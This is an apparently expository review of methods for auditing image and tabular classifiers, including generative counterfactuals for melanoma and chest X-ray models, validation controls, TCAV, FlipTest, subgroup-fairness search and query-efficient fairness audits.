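Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) describes how two dermatologists then reviewed the pictures. For each pair, they chose the picture that looked more like melanoma and noted which attributes differed. The team used these notes to build a profile of each classifier, based on how often each attribute appeared and which way it pushed the output. Suppose the reviewers mention darker pigment in 60 of 100 pairs, and the darker picture is the "malignant" one in 55 of those. Pigment would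 then be a common cue with a clear direction. Hair that differs in only five pairs would rank low, even if it decided the output in all five.

All five classifiers relied at least partly on features that dermatologists also use, such as darker pigmentation, atypical pigment patterns and a larger number of colours. Stanford HAI also mentions the blue-white veil, in which blue pigment shows beneath a whitish glaze. But one or more classifiers responded to the pinkness of the surrounding skin or to hair, and one responded to darker images and cooler colours. Rahman and colleagues describe the illegitimate cues in this audit as background skin texture and colour balance. DeGrave says the pinkness could come from the lighting. Roxana Daneshjou, the senior co-author at Stanford, suggests that one training set may have contained many melanomas on hairy skin, but counterfactuals alone can't confirm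 this.

Some errors came from valid cues. When heavy pigmentation led a classifier to call a benign lesion malignant, the team considered the mistake reasonable because a dermatologist would probably have ordered a biopsy of the lesion.

Someone who could only photograph moles with one of the phone apps could not repeat this audit, because training such a generator normally requires the target classifier's gradients.

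### Eight tasks and an expert panel

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, used StylEx, the GAN trained with the target classifier in its loss, so reviewers could look at one attribute at a time. They trained classifiers for eight tasks on chest X-rays and photographs of the retina and the outside of the eye. Doctors already do some of these tasks, such as spotting a cataract, but are not trained to do others, such as telling from a retina whether someone smokes. A panel of clinicians, social scientists and machine-learning engineers described what changed in the pictures and proposed reasons.

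The plan was to explain only accurate classifiers, with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. But four of the eight classifiers fell below 0.8, and those for smoking and high blood sugar reached only about 0.7, so the explanations of these two describe classifiers that learned rather little.

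On chest X-rays, three attributes raised the predicted probability of an abnormality. Two were known signs, an enlarged left ventricle and a widening around the aorta. The third was the exposure of the image, which is not a sign of disease. The panel suspected that portable X-ray machines explained this, because hospitals often use them for sicker patients and their exposure varies more. If so, the classifier was partly detecting how the hospital took the image. The direction of the effect is uncertain because Lang and colleagues describe the suspect images as darker and over-exposed in their results, but as under-exposed in their abstract.

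Another classifier gave a higher probability of low haemoglobin when the generator drew thicker eyeliner. Lang and colleagues had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and the eyeliner attribute was correlated with its prediction of "female". Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so eyeliner was probably a proxy for sex.

The panel's explanations are hypotheses, and some seem strained. In the classifier that predicted race from chest X-rays, a higher collarbone lowered the probability of "Black". The panel associated high collarbones with bedside X-rays and expected more of those among Black patients, who have higher hospitalisation rates. By that reasoning, a higher collarbone should have raised the probability. The panel then pointed out that white patients made up an unusually large share of the bedside images in this data set. This may well be right, but an explanation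 that could fit an effect in either direction needs a separate test. For some other attributes, the experts could see a change but could not describe or explain it.

### Does the picture show the target or the generator?

Both audits rely on images generated by a second trained network. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that this uses one black box to explain another, so a change in the image may reflect what the generator learned as normal, or a chance result of the search, rather than the target classifier's decision boundary.

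The target's output did change, but it is uncertain which change in the picture caused it. Suppose that eyes with heavy eyeliner also tend to have darker lashes in the training photographs. A generator may draw both together, and reviewers will name the eyeliner because it is easier to see, even if the target responded to the lashes. The generator may also leave out a feature that matters, as the GAN trained without the target did with retinal disease, and this error is harder to notice.

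Lang and colleagues treat the cataract task as a positive control because StylEx produced the lens spokes that clinicians expect. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the spokes. The generator was trained on the same photographs as the classifier, so changing an attribute to add spokes may also add features that usually accompany them.

Realism doesn't either. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes diffusion counterfactuals of the retina that eye specialists could hardly distinguish from real images. Realism can even hinder an audit. If two features nearly always occur together, a realistic image has to change both, but an auditor needs to change them separately to learn which one matters.

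### Counterfactuals without a generator

Kelly and colleagues respond with a method that needs no generator. They start from images that the target labels as diseased and use a program called ReX to find the pixels responsible. ReX divides an image into four parts, blanks out different combinations of them, and checks which combinations keep the label. It then subdivides the parts that matter and repeats the process from several random starting divisions. The result is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the label when everything else is blank. A stricter version, the "complete explanation", also requires that blanking those pixels in the original image removes the label.

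To explain an image that the target classifies as healthy, the program finds the most similar diseased image and collects the pixel values from that image's explanation. It places a small rectangle on the healthy image, moves the values inside it towards the collected ones, and queries the target. If the label does not change, the program takes larger steps, then tries a larger rectangle. An optional last step smooths the edges. The search uses only labels, so an auditor with query access and a suitable set of images could run it.

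Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain-scan slices and 277 skin lesions that the target classifiers had labelled negative. With complete explanations, it changed the label of 85% of the brain slices while staying within 0.25 of the original on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. It changed the label of 67% of the skin lesions within a looser limit of 0.48. They compared it with a diffusion model and with *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022), a GAN built to explain medical classifiers to non-experts. When the limit was loose enough, both of these changed the labels of more skin lesions than the method did, but they altered far more of the image.

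The GAN's counterfactuals were also much more alike than the images they came from, which suggests that it had learned one transformation and applied it to every image. This similarity seems to come from the generator, though Kelly and colleagues note that a shortcut in the target classifier may have contributed to it. Even this case therefore doesn't clearly separate the generator's effects from the classifier's.

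The comparison favours Kelly and colleagues' own method because it rewards small changes, which their search is designed to make. It doesn't test whether the edits show what the target usually relies on. They also deliberately give up clinical plausibility, arguing that an auditor wants to know if a tiny, medically meaningless edit turns "healthy" into "diseased". That is true, but, as with an adversarial example, a dermatologist can't readily say what a shifted patch of pixel values represents. A small patch is also unlikely to reveal a dependence on exposure or colour balance, which affect the whole image.

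ReX can also introduce artefacts, because a classifier may respond oddly to a partly blank image unlike anything in its training data. The choice of reference images limits which changes the method can try. Clinicians have not yet tested whether the results help them.

### An audit that failed its own test

Rahman and colleagues kept the generator and tested it with known-answer controls, classifiers they had trained to detect one chosen feature. If an audit of such a classifier finds a different feature, either the audit or the control is faulty.

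Their generator is a diffusion model trained on ISIC 2020, a public collection of skin images. It receives seven numbers between 0 and 1, one for each structure on a checklist that dermatologists use: pigment network, blue-whitish veil, vascular structures, pigmentation, streaks, dots and globules, and regression structures (areas where the lesion has partly disappeared). A network called the labeller estimated these numbers for every training image. A separately trained network, the evaluator, measured what changed in the generated images.

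To audit a classifier, Rahman and colleagues change one of these "knobs" from 0 to 1 while holding the other six and the starting noise fixed. They measure the effect as the average change in the classifier's logit. As with DiME, the same generator can be used to audit any melanoma classifier, but with this method the auditor needs only the classifier's scores.

In the first tests, about four in five of the generator's pictures had average colours outside the range that covers 99% of real images. This happened because the average values of the random starting noise largely determined the colour of the finished picture. Correcting the noise reduced the share of pictures outside the range to between 6.6% and 13.3%. Changing only the colour of a picture moved the melanoma classifiers' logits by 0.84 to 2.49 on average, so without the correction, part of the audit would have measured their response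 to unrealistic colours.

Before running the audit, Rahman and colleagues wrote a rule into the code for two control classifiers, one for pigmentation and one for blue-whitish veil. For each, the matching knob had to produce the largest positive and significant effect in at least three of four settings. In these settings, the other knobs took their values from real benign images, real melanomas, or an exaggerated profile of either. A negative control classifier, trained on shuffled melanoma labels, had to respond less than a quarter as strongly as the real melanoma classifiers.

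The pigmentation control passed in all four settings, and the negative control also passed. The veil control failed in all four settings, so the audit was invalid under its own rule.

The problem lay largely in the control, the "veil" classifier. Rahman and colleagues had trained it using the quarter of images with the highest veil values as positives and the lowest quarter as negatives. But hardly any lesion in the collection has a veil. Only 41 of 33,126 images had a value of at least 0.5, and the median was 0.0004. The two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil, compared with 1.22 in vascular structures, so the classifier had mostly learned something else. Its logit rose by 4.9 when they turned either the vascular or the pigmentation knob on the generator, but by only 1.2 when they turned the veil knob. The generator may also have contributed, because its veil knob was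 one of three that did not control their own feature well.

### Matched controls

Rahman and colleagues then built better controls for the four features whose original controls had worked best. For each feature, they paired each image that had a high value with one that had a low value, the same melanoma label and nearly the same values for the other six features. The paired groups differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations in the chosen feature and by at most 0.158 in any other. A classifier trained on these pairs can learn little except differences in the chosen feature and in anything the labels don't cover.

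The audit identified the right feature in all 16 matched controls, which were four classifiers each for pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression. Adjusting the right feature raised the classifiers' logits by 3.1 to 8.8.

The labeller had supplied the values for both the generator and the controls, so the two could have agreed because they shared its mistakes. Rahman and colleagues repeated the test with controls labelled by the evaluator, and the audit was right in all 12 cases. They left out regression because it had only 37 training pairs, below the minimum of 50. The labeller and the evaluator had learned from the same expert-labelled images, so they may still share some errors.

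These counts overstate the evidence because the four classifiers for each feature use the same pairs and differ only in their random starting point or architecture. The evidence is closer to four successes out of four, then three out of three. Rahman and colleagues also designed the matched controls after the first audit had failed, although they fixed each pass rule before the run that tested it.

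### Concept activation vectors on the same controls

The main comparison method was testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, which looks inside the target instead of altering its input. The auditor passes two sets of images through the target, one showing a concept such as streaks and one random, and records the activations in a chosen layer. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The direction that it finds from "random" to "streaks" is the concept activation vector, $v$. For $n$ test images, the TCAV score is

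$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i:\nabla_a f(a_i)\cdot v>0\},$$

where $a_i$ are the activations for image $i$ and $f$ gives the target's logit from them. If a small step towards "streaks" raises the melanoma logit for 80 images out of 100, the score is 0.8. The auditor compares it with scores for vectors made from random sets of images.

| Method | What it needs from the target | Matched controls, labeller's labels | Matched controls, evaluator's labels |
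|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion counterfactuals | Scores | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |
| TCAV, Rahman and colleagues' version | Activations and gradients | 11 of 16 | Not tested |
| TCAV, Captum software library | Activations and gradients | 0 of 3 | Not tested |
| Regression on evaluator's readings | Scores | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12, but circular |

TCAV did worse despite having more access, partly for a technical reason. In two of the three architectures, only an averaging step and a linear output follow the last layer tested, so the gradient there is the same for every image. In any one run, a step along $v$ therefore raises the logit for all images or for none, and the score can only be 1 or 0. The results apply to these implementations and layers, and other versions of TCAV might do better.

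TCAV had passed the faulty veil control, but the counterfactual audit had failed it. TCAV's example images of "veil" came from the same misleading labels used to train the control classifier, so both had the same error and their results agreed.

The method in the last row of the table uses regression to predict the target's logit on real photographs from the evaluator's readings and the average colour, without altering any images. It passed every control and gave the most consistent answers across retrained classifiers. But on the actual melanoma classifiers, it ranked vascular structures first and gave regression structures a negative effect, whereas the counterfactual audit found a large positive effect for regression structures and almost none for vascular ones. The matching helps explain how both methods could pass, because it removes most of the correlation between features, and correlated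 features make this kind of regression unreliable. A method can pass on matched controls and still give misleading results on a target trained on ordinary data.

### Classifiers trained on shuffled labels

Rahman and colleagues trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels to see what an audit finds when a classifier has learned nothing about melanoma. Shuffling the labels removes any real connection between image and diagnosis, but each classifier's output still depends on the image, and a large shift in colour or contrast will often change it.

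The significance test flagged 13% of the combinations of knob and setting as positive effects. The test treats each generated sequence of pictures as a separate observation, so even a tiny response can be significant if it is consistent across pictures. A significant result therefore shows that this network responds, but not that the response has anything to do with melanoma. The rule for the matched controls would have accepted 4 of the 18 as pigmentation detectors and another as a pigment-network detector.

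The original negative control had passed only because its logits varied so little. Its largest effect was 0.091 logits, compared with a median of 3.99 for the melanoma classifiers. But its logits had a standard deviation of only 0.12 on real images, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers, so its largest effect was about three quarters of a standard deviation. Measured in standard deviations, the control responded 47% as strongly as the melanoma classifiers, well over the 25% limit.

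Rahman and colleagues then tried a stricter measure. They subtracted the largest effect of any other knob from the effect of the right knob, and divided this margin by the standard deviation of the classifier's logits. The measure separated all the matched controls for pigment network and vascular structures, and seven of the eight for pigmentation, from all the shuffled-label classifiers. The regression controls had margins near zero, so their earlier passes look weak. The team introduced this measure after the results were known, so it needs a fresh test.

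### How far the pigmentation finding holds

The main finding is that real melanoma classifiers respond to pigmentation. Turning the pigmentation knob raised the melanoma logit in all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020, by 3.12 on average, enough to raise a predicted probability from 10% to 72%. It also raised the logit in all six classifiers trained on another dataset, HAM10000. The regression effect held in only one of those six.

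The result holds up against the shuffled-label classifiers but is less striking. The average pigmentation effect, measured in each classifier's own standard deviations, was 1.01 for the six main melanoma classifiers and 0.23 for the shuffled-label ones. However, the 95th percentile for the shuffled-label classifiers was 0.88, so a few classifiers that had learned nothing about melanoma responded nearly as much as the main six did on average.

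The pigmentation knob also changes other features. It raised the evaluator's readings for pigmentation and streaks by 3.2 standard deviations each, and its reading for blue-whitish veil by 7.2. Rahman and colleagues call this cross-talk, and it is an example of concept leakage, in which a control labelled with one concept also changes others. Because veils are rare, a standard deviation of the veil reading may be small, so 7.2 could exaggerate the change a person would see. Even so, someone who read only the knob's label might attribute an effect of the veil to pigmentation.

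To separate the two, Rahman and colleagues fitted a regression to the changes in the generated pictures. The veil accounted for 3% to 18% of the pigmentation knob's effect, and pigmentation and overall colour each accounted for more. In the 31 picture sequences where pigmentation changed more than any other measured feature, the melanoma logit still rose by about 2. The leak therefore does not seem to explain the main finding, though the measured changes explained at most 29% of the variation in the logits.

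Leakage can also hide an effect. The vascular knob barely changed the ISIC 2020 classifiers' melanoma scores on average. According to the same regression, the classifiers did respond to vascular structures, but the knob also reduced other features that raise the score, which cancelled part of the response.

### What to check before believing a counterfactual

The easiest check is to test the named cue without the generator. An auditor who suspects exposure or colour balance can adjust both in real images with ordinary editing software and query the target again. Testing eyeliner, like testing glasses, requires paired photographs. These tests need only query access, and they are the most direct way to check whether the effect is an artifact of the generator.

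When no such edit is possible, as with a pigment network, the auditor has to measure everything the generator changed. The network used for measuring should not have been used to train the generator and, if possible, should have been trained on different images. Doctors who don't know which generator setting was changed could check the same pictures. The melanoma study did not include this step, though DeGrave's dermatologists came close to doing it.

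Known-answer and shuffled-label controls require no further access to the target, because the auditor trains them. They require data, computing power and preferably knowledge of the target's architecture, which an outsider may not have. One shuffled-label classifier is too few. Even a comparison with 18 cannot give a tail probability below 1 in 19, or 0.053, which is slightly above the usual 5% threshold.

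The auditor should also set the pass rule in advance and publish the failures. Rahman and colleagues printed a digital fingerprint of their later rules before the runs. They acknowledge that the fingerprint identifies a rule's text but can't prove when they wrote it, so registering the rule with an outside body would be stronger evidence of timing.

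## Adversarial tests for discrimination

An auditor who suspects discrimination usually starts with averages, such as the demographic parity gap (the difference between groups in the rate of positive answers). Other measures compare error rates, such as the false positive rate (the share of truly negative cases that get a positive answer). *P2NIA* (2025) points out that these measures need more than the target's answers. The auditor also needs inputs that represent the population, each person's protected attribute and, for error rates, the correct labels.

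Averages can hide serious harm to subgroups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a population split equally among black men, black women, white men and white women. A classifier accepts every black man and every white woman, and rejects everyone else. The acceptance rate is then 50% for men, women, black people and white people, so a test on race or gender alone finds no gap, even though the classifier rejects every black woman.

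An auditor needs a way to find the groups that matter. Testing every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical, because 20 yes-or-no attributes define about a million groups. The auditor also cannot demand equal treatment for every conceivable group, because "the people this classifier got wrong" is itself a group, and every imperfect classifier fails that group.

### Matching people across groups

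*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) examines whether a model would have treated a person differently if that person had belonged to another group. It matches each member of one group to a similar member of the other. Changing only the entry for sex in an applicant's record is not enough, because many models don't take sex as an input but respond to features that correlate with it. A causal model could predict how the rest of the record would change, but only under assumptions that the auditor may be unable to defend.

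Optimal transport is the cheapest such matching. Given $n$ women $x_1,\dots,x_n$, $n$ men, and a cost $c$ that measures how different two people are, it pairs each woman with a different man $f(x_i)$ so as to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c(x_i,f(x_i)).$$

Black and colleagues add up the absolute differences in all features and square the sum. Each man can be matched only once, so a woman is not always matched with the man most like her.

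In an invented example, there are ten applicants, five women and five men. The target accepts an applicant if years of experience plus hair length in inches is at least 10. Each pair of numbers in the table lists experience, then hair length.

| Woman | Decision | Her counterpart | Decision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (4, 7) | Yes | (4, 3) | No | 16 |
| Beth (7, 1) | No | (10, 1) | Yes | 9 |
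| Cleo (1, 2) | No | (2, 1) | No | 4 |
| Dina (12, 4) | Yes | (13, 3) | Yes | 4 |
| Eve (9, 6) | Yes | (10, 5) | Yes | 4 |

The target hires three of the five women and three of the five men, so there is no demographic parity gap. But Ana and Beth got different decisions from their male counterparts, so they make up the flipset. Ana is in the positive flipset because the target hired her but not her counterpart, and Beth is in the negative flipset for the opposite reason. Each man is the counterpart of exactly one woman, so the number of women hired minus the number of men hired equals the size of the positive flipset minus the size of the negative one. The target therefore satisfies demographic parity whenever the two flipsets are the same size, even if both are large.

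The transparency report then compares the people in each flipset with their counterparts. It ranks the features by the average difference and, separately, by the average sign of the difference, which shows how consistent the direction is. Ana differs from her counterpart only in that her hair is four inches longer, and Beth differs from hers only in having three fewer years of experience. An employer could probably justify a decision based on experience, but hardly one based on hair length.

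FlipTest would also expose the classifier that favours black men and white women. If the cost function matches men with men and women with women, every black person has a white counterpart who receives the opposite decision.

### A GAN in place of the exact matching

A linear program can find the exact matching, but it needs a variable for every possible pair, or 100 million variables for two groups of 10,000. It gives no counterpart for anyone outside the sample, and its matches are unstable because it can choose only among the people in the sample. When Black and colleagues held one person fixed and redrew everyone else 100 times, that person's counterpart varied far more under exact matching than with a GAN.

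Their generator takes a woman's record instead of a latent code and returns the record of a synthetic man. They use a Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator gives a score with no fixed range instead of a probability. With $S$ for the women and $S'$ for the men, the discriminator minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x'\in S'}D(x')-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\in S}D(G(x)),$$

so it learns to give real men low scores and synthetic men high ones. The generator minimises

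$$L_G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\in S}D(G(x))+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{x\in S}c(x,G(x)).$$

The first term makes the synthetic men resemble real ones. The second, which Black and colleagues added, keeps each synthetic man close to the woman he was made from. Without it, the generator could turn any woman into any man, as long as the synthetic men as a group resembled the real ones. In practice, the two groups match only approximately. If the match were exact, the first term would be the same for every generator that achieved it, and minimising the second would give the optimal transport mapping.

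This training does not use the target model. The auditor queries the model twice per person, once with the real record and once with the counterpart, and needs only the labels it returns. An auditor with query access can therefore use FlipTest, provided that they have suitable records for both groups.

Errors in the GAN's mapping can also cause flips. Black and colleagues counted these flips in a control experiment, described in detail in an earlier version of *FlipTest*. The two groups had the same distribution on three features and differed on three others. The target model used only the first three, so it could not treat the groups differently. It was trained on random labels, which gave it a very irregular decision boundary and made small mapping errors more likely to change a decision. Of 10,000 people, 167 flipped from positive to negative and 148 from negative to positive, or about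 3% of the positive decisions and 3% of the negative ones.

### Policing and hiring

Black and colleagues then tested a classifier that they had deliberately biased. The classifier used data from Chicago's Strategic Subject List, a collection of arrest records for predicting who will be involved in violent crime. It relied only on age and past narcotics arrests, which correlate with race in these data. Of the 3,683 black people it marked as high risk, 1,290 (35%) had a white counterpart marked as low risk. In the control, about 3% of the positive decisions flipped. Of the 37,877 black people the biased classifier marked as low risk, only 4 had a high-risk counterpart, so nearly all the flips were from high risk to low risk.

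The transparency report correctly ranked narcotics arrests first. People in the positive flipset had 1.32 standard deviations more narcotics arrests than their counterparts, and the average sign of 0.99 shows that this difference held for almost every pair. Age had the largest weight in the classifier but scored near zero in the report, because the matched people were about the same age. The report therefore shows which differences between the groups go with a changed decision, not which features the classifier relies on most. It can also mislead. For a second biased classifier, the most consistent difference was in the trend in a person's recent criminal activity, which that classifier did not use.

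In the hiring case, the data were synthetic and the target was a linear model that an earlier algorithm had trained to equalise hiring rates between men and women. The model selected similar shares of men (27%) and women (30%), but 19% of the women received a different decision from their male counterparts, about six times the share in the control. Of 10,000 women, 1,215 were selected while their counterparts were rejected, and 715 were rejected while their counterparts were selected.

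The favoured women had hair 1.6 standard deviations longer than their counterparts', and the disfavoured women had 1.3 standard deviations less work experience. The model's weights, 1.4 for hair length and 1.2 for experience, confirmed that it used both features. The model had raised women's hiring rate by rewarding long hair, which did not help women with short hair.

These results allow a rough check on the GAN, because with an exact mapping the difference in size between the flipsets would equal the gap in rates. In the hiring case, the flipsets differ in size by 5% of the women, but the hiring rates differ by about 3 percentage points. In the policing case, the flipsets differ in size by 3.1% of the black subjects, while the rates, about 9% and 5%, differ by roughly 4 points. These errors are too small to explain the main findings, but they would matter in an audit that found only a few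 flips. Any auditor can repeat this check without additional resources.

### From a flip to a finding of discrimination

A single flip is weak evidence of how the target treats that person. In the control, 315 people flipped although the target treated the groups alike, and their individual results would not have revealed the error. Someone close to the decision boundary may flip because of a small error in the generator, and a different sample or cost function could give the same person a different counterpart. Such errors are much less likely to produce 1,290 flips in one direction, nearly all involving more narcotics arrests. Black and colleagues therefore draw conclusions about subgroups, not individuals.

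Even a pattern across many people can result from the matching. In another test, Black and colleagues mapped only people whose true label was high risk. The 629 white people with this label were all quite young, while the ages of the 5,335 black people varied more. The generator therefore had to map some older black people to younger white counterparts, whom the classifier, which relied heavily on age, marked as high risk. This probably explains many of the 102 flips from low to high risk.

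Black and colleagues note that US law on disparate impact and UK law on indirect discrimination do not require proof that the protected attribute caused the decision. A genuine statistical pattern can therefore be relevant evidence, but it does not prove unlawful discrimination, because an employer may be able to justify the difference in outcomes by "business necessity".

The choice of comparison partly depends on whether the difference between groups is a legitimate reason for different scores. Black and colleagues constructed an example in which one group has more prior arrests than the other and the target depends only on arrests. An earlier tool, FairTest, searches for affected subgroups by comparing people with similar features. It found a disparity between the groups as a whole, but the disparity shrank among people with similar numbers of arrests. FlipTest matched people with different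 numbers of arrests, and the model's output changed for 2,572 of 10,000 people, all in the same direction. FairTest makes the fairer comparison if arrests are a legitimate reason for a high score, but if the arrests themselves reflect biased policing, comparing people with similar numbers of arrests hides that bias.

FlipTest assumes that the model's owner is not trying to evade the test, and it handles only yes-or-no decisions. Its GAN needs tuning for each data set and may work poorly on variables with many categories, such as occupation or postcode.

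### The Learner and the Auditor

FlipTest compares two groups that the auditor has named in advance. Kearns and colleagues instead search for the worst-treated group among all those that a chosen type of rule can define from the protected attributes. They score a group $g$ by

$$\alpha(g)\,\beta(g),$$

where $\alpha$ is the group's share of the population and $\beta$ is the difference between its rate of positive answers and the overall rate. The black men in the opening example score $0.25\times0.5=0.125$. For false positives, the same formula applies to people whose true label is negative.

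Multiplying the gap by the group's size keeps the search from selecting tiny groups whose rates are mostly noise, but it can make severe harm look minor. If half the population gets a favorable decision but no one in a group making up 1% of the population does, that group scores only 0.005. A group containing half the population gets the same score if its rate is one percentage point below average. An auditor should therefore report the size and the gap separately.

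Kearns and colleagues use this score in a game for training fair classifiers. One player, the Learner, chooses a classifier $h$, and the other, the Auditor, chooses a group $g$. The payoff is

$$U(h,g)=\mathrm{err}(h)+C\,\big[\alpha(g)\,\beta(g,h)-\gamma\big],$$

where $\mathrm{err}(h)$ is the classifier's error rate, $\gamma$ is the permitted unfairness and $C$ sets the size of the penalty. The Learner tries to make $U$ small and the Auditor tries to make it large, so the game is zero-sum. If no group exceeds $\gamma$, the Auditor names none and there is no penalty. In the version that Kearns and colleagues implemented, each player responds in every round to the average of the other's past choices.

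Auditing a finished classifier $h$ uses only the Auditor's part of the game. The classifier stays fixed, and the Auditor searches for the group $g$ with the largest $\alpha(g)\,\beta(g,h)$.

### Why the worst group is hard to find

The proof turns this search into a prediction problem. Suppose the target says yes to half the population, and a group of size $\alpha$ gets a yes at the higher rate $\tfrac12+\beta$. Now predict "yes" for everyone in the group and "no" for everyone else. The prediction is right for $\alpha(\tfrac12+\beta)$ of the population inside the group and for $\tfrac12-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}+\alpha\beta$ outside it, which adds up to

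$$\tfrac12+2\alpha\beta.$$

The accuracy for the black men is 75%. If a group's rate is below average, the same argument works with the predictions reversed. So the most unfair group is also the one that best predicts the target's answers, and a method for finding either one also finds the other. Kearns and colleagues prove a version of this with looser bounds.

The prediction problem is called weak agnostic learning. The learner must find a rule that beats guessing whenever some permitted rule does so by a clear margin. "Agnostic" means that no permitted rule has to be perfect. Under standard computational assumptions, no efficient method can find the worst group in every data set, even when groups are defined by simple rules such as "female and over 50 and disabled" or a weighted sum of attributes with a cut-off. Extra queries don't remove this difficulty, which comes from searching through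 the groups.

The equivalence also means that a learning method that succeeds on a particular data set can serve as an auditor for it, and ordinary methods often do well on problems that are hard in the worst case. The auditor trains a classifier to predict the target's answers from the protected attributes alone. It needs only these answers from the target and doesn't need to know what other inputs the target uses.

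### What the practical search found

Kearns and colleagues ran the game on records of 1,994 US communities, with classifiers that predicted which had high rates of violent crime. The Auditor used linear regression to search for groups defined by 18 attributes, most of them racial. At one extreme, a classifier had an error rate of about 12% and an unfairness of 0.025. That could mean a gap of 25 percentage points in the false positive rate for a group making up a tenth of the population. At the other extreme, the Auditor found no unfairness, but the error rate was 21%.

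In a follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), Kearns, Neel and colleagues also tested classifiers trained to equalise false positive rates on each protected attribute separately. On three of the four data sets, all except a law-school one, these classifiers were clearly less fair to subgroups than those trained in the game. Hidden subgroup unfairness can therefore arise in ordinary training, without anyone intending it.

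The regression is only a heuristic, so the worst group it finds gives a lower bound on the true unfairness. Kearns and colleagues checked it on the community data by using only two protected attributes and testing 400 groups by brute force. Before any fairness training, 61% of these groups had unfairness scores above 0.02. After 1,301 rounds, all of them scored below 0.0028. This is reassuring for two attributes, but the same grid over 18 attributes would contain more than $10^{23}$ groups, too many to check by brute force.

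All these results come from the same data that the players searched. In a real audit, a search through so many groups will find some that look badly treated only because of chance. An auditor can guard against this by searching one half of the data and measuring the gap in the other half.

The search also misses groups that the protected attributes can't define. In the hiring case, an Auditor given only sex would have found a gap of three points but nothing about short-haired women.

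### Fairness audits with fewer queries

Each of these methods may need thousands of queries, and so may a simple comparison of two groups. If the target model gives a positive result about half the time, an auditor who samples at random needs about 4,800 people from each group to measure the gap in positive rates to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. In 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured how queries and deeper access affect such estimates. Other researchers have used only query access and tried to choose better queries.

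*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates the difference in AUC, or ranking accuracy, between two groups for language models that score texts. Its method, BAFA, trains two surrogate models that must both reproduce the target's answers so far within a set tolerance. BAFA trains one to make the gap between the groups as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. It then queries the target on the texts where the surrogates disagree most, retrains both and repeats. If the surrogates end up with gaps of 0.12 and 0.16, the estimate is 0.14 ± 0.02.

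The idea builds on a 2022 method by Yan and Zhang. Hartmann and colleagues consider that method impractical for language models because its surrogate has to imitate the target closely. BAFA's surrogates only have to show which texts to query next.

Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on a hate-speech classifier with a deliberately added gap of about 0.14, and on GPT-4.1-mini, which predicted people's occupations from short biographies. The table gives the number of queries before the average error over 20 runs first fell below the limit. The comparison method, stratified sampling, draws texts at random within each group.

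| Target | Error limit | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold reduction in queries in the first row is the most favourable case. The gap there was large, and the target and the surrogates were all versions of the language model BERT. For GPT-4.1-mini, the reduction was about fivefold at the stricter limit, and BAFA did worse than random sampling for roughly the first 100 queries. The true gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor who guessed zero would already have met the looser limit, and even an error of 0.02 can be as large as the gap.

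BAFA reduces the number of queries but not the amount of computation, because it retrains the surrogates in every round. It also needs correct labels and group membership for the texts. The true gap lay between the two surrogates' estimates more than 95% of the time for the hate-speech classifier, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini. Hartmann and colleagues therefore advise against treating this interval as a guarantee when the surrogate and the target have different architectures.

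Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, present ALeBi, a method that learns only how the target's answers compare between groups instead of imitating the target. It estimates the largest gap between any two groups and shows where in the data the disparities are greatest. They prove limits on the number of queries, which depend on how many comparisons between groups the auditor might have to check one by one. Learning less about the target also makes it harder to copy the model through an audit, so owners may be more willing to allow one.

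All these reductions in queries depend on honest answers. Each false answer matters more when there are few queries, and an owner who recognises an audit can change the answers to look fair. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proposes checking for such changes with labelled data the auditor already holds. Ajarra and Basu offer a version of ALeBi that tolerates some false answers, but only if the chance of any one comparison being falsified stays below one half.

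## Searching for inputs that make the target fail

The fairness searches in the previous section are limited to people whose records the auditor already holds. A target can also fail on inputs that nobody has collected, such as an image of a familiar object in an unusual place. To find these, the auditor needs a source of new inputs and a way to steer it towards ones that make the target fail. For images, the source is usually a pretrained generator, which keeps the inputs realistic.

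The search changes the latent code step by step to raise a score that measures how close the target is to a wrong answer. A counterfactual search works in much the same way but has to stay close to one photograph, whereas a failure search can use any image the generator can produce.

### A patch, a guess and a pasted photograph

*Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) describes such a search, run with gradient access on a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A generator, BigGAN, drew a patch that covered a sixteenth of a photograph, and the search adjusted BigGAN's internal values until the patch pushed the classifier towards a chosen wrong class. The patch had to work on average over many photographs and positions, so its effect could not depend on the peculiarities of one photograph.

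In one case, the photographs showed bees and the chosen class was "fly". An ordinary pixel search produced a fine-grained texture with no recognisable objects, while the latent search produced coloured circles. This suggests that the target classifies a bee next to coloured balls as a fly, but it is only a guess, because the patch may also contain a pattern that people overlook but that affects the target.

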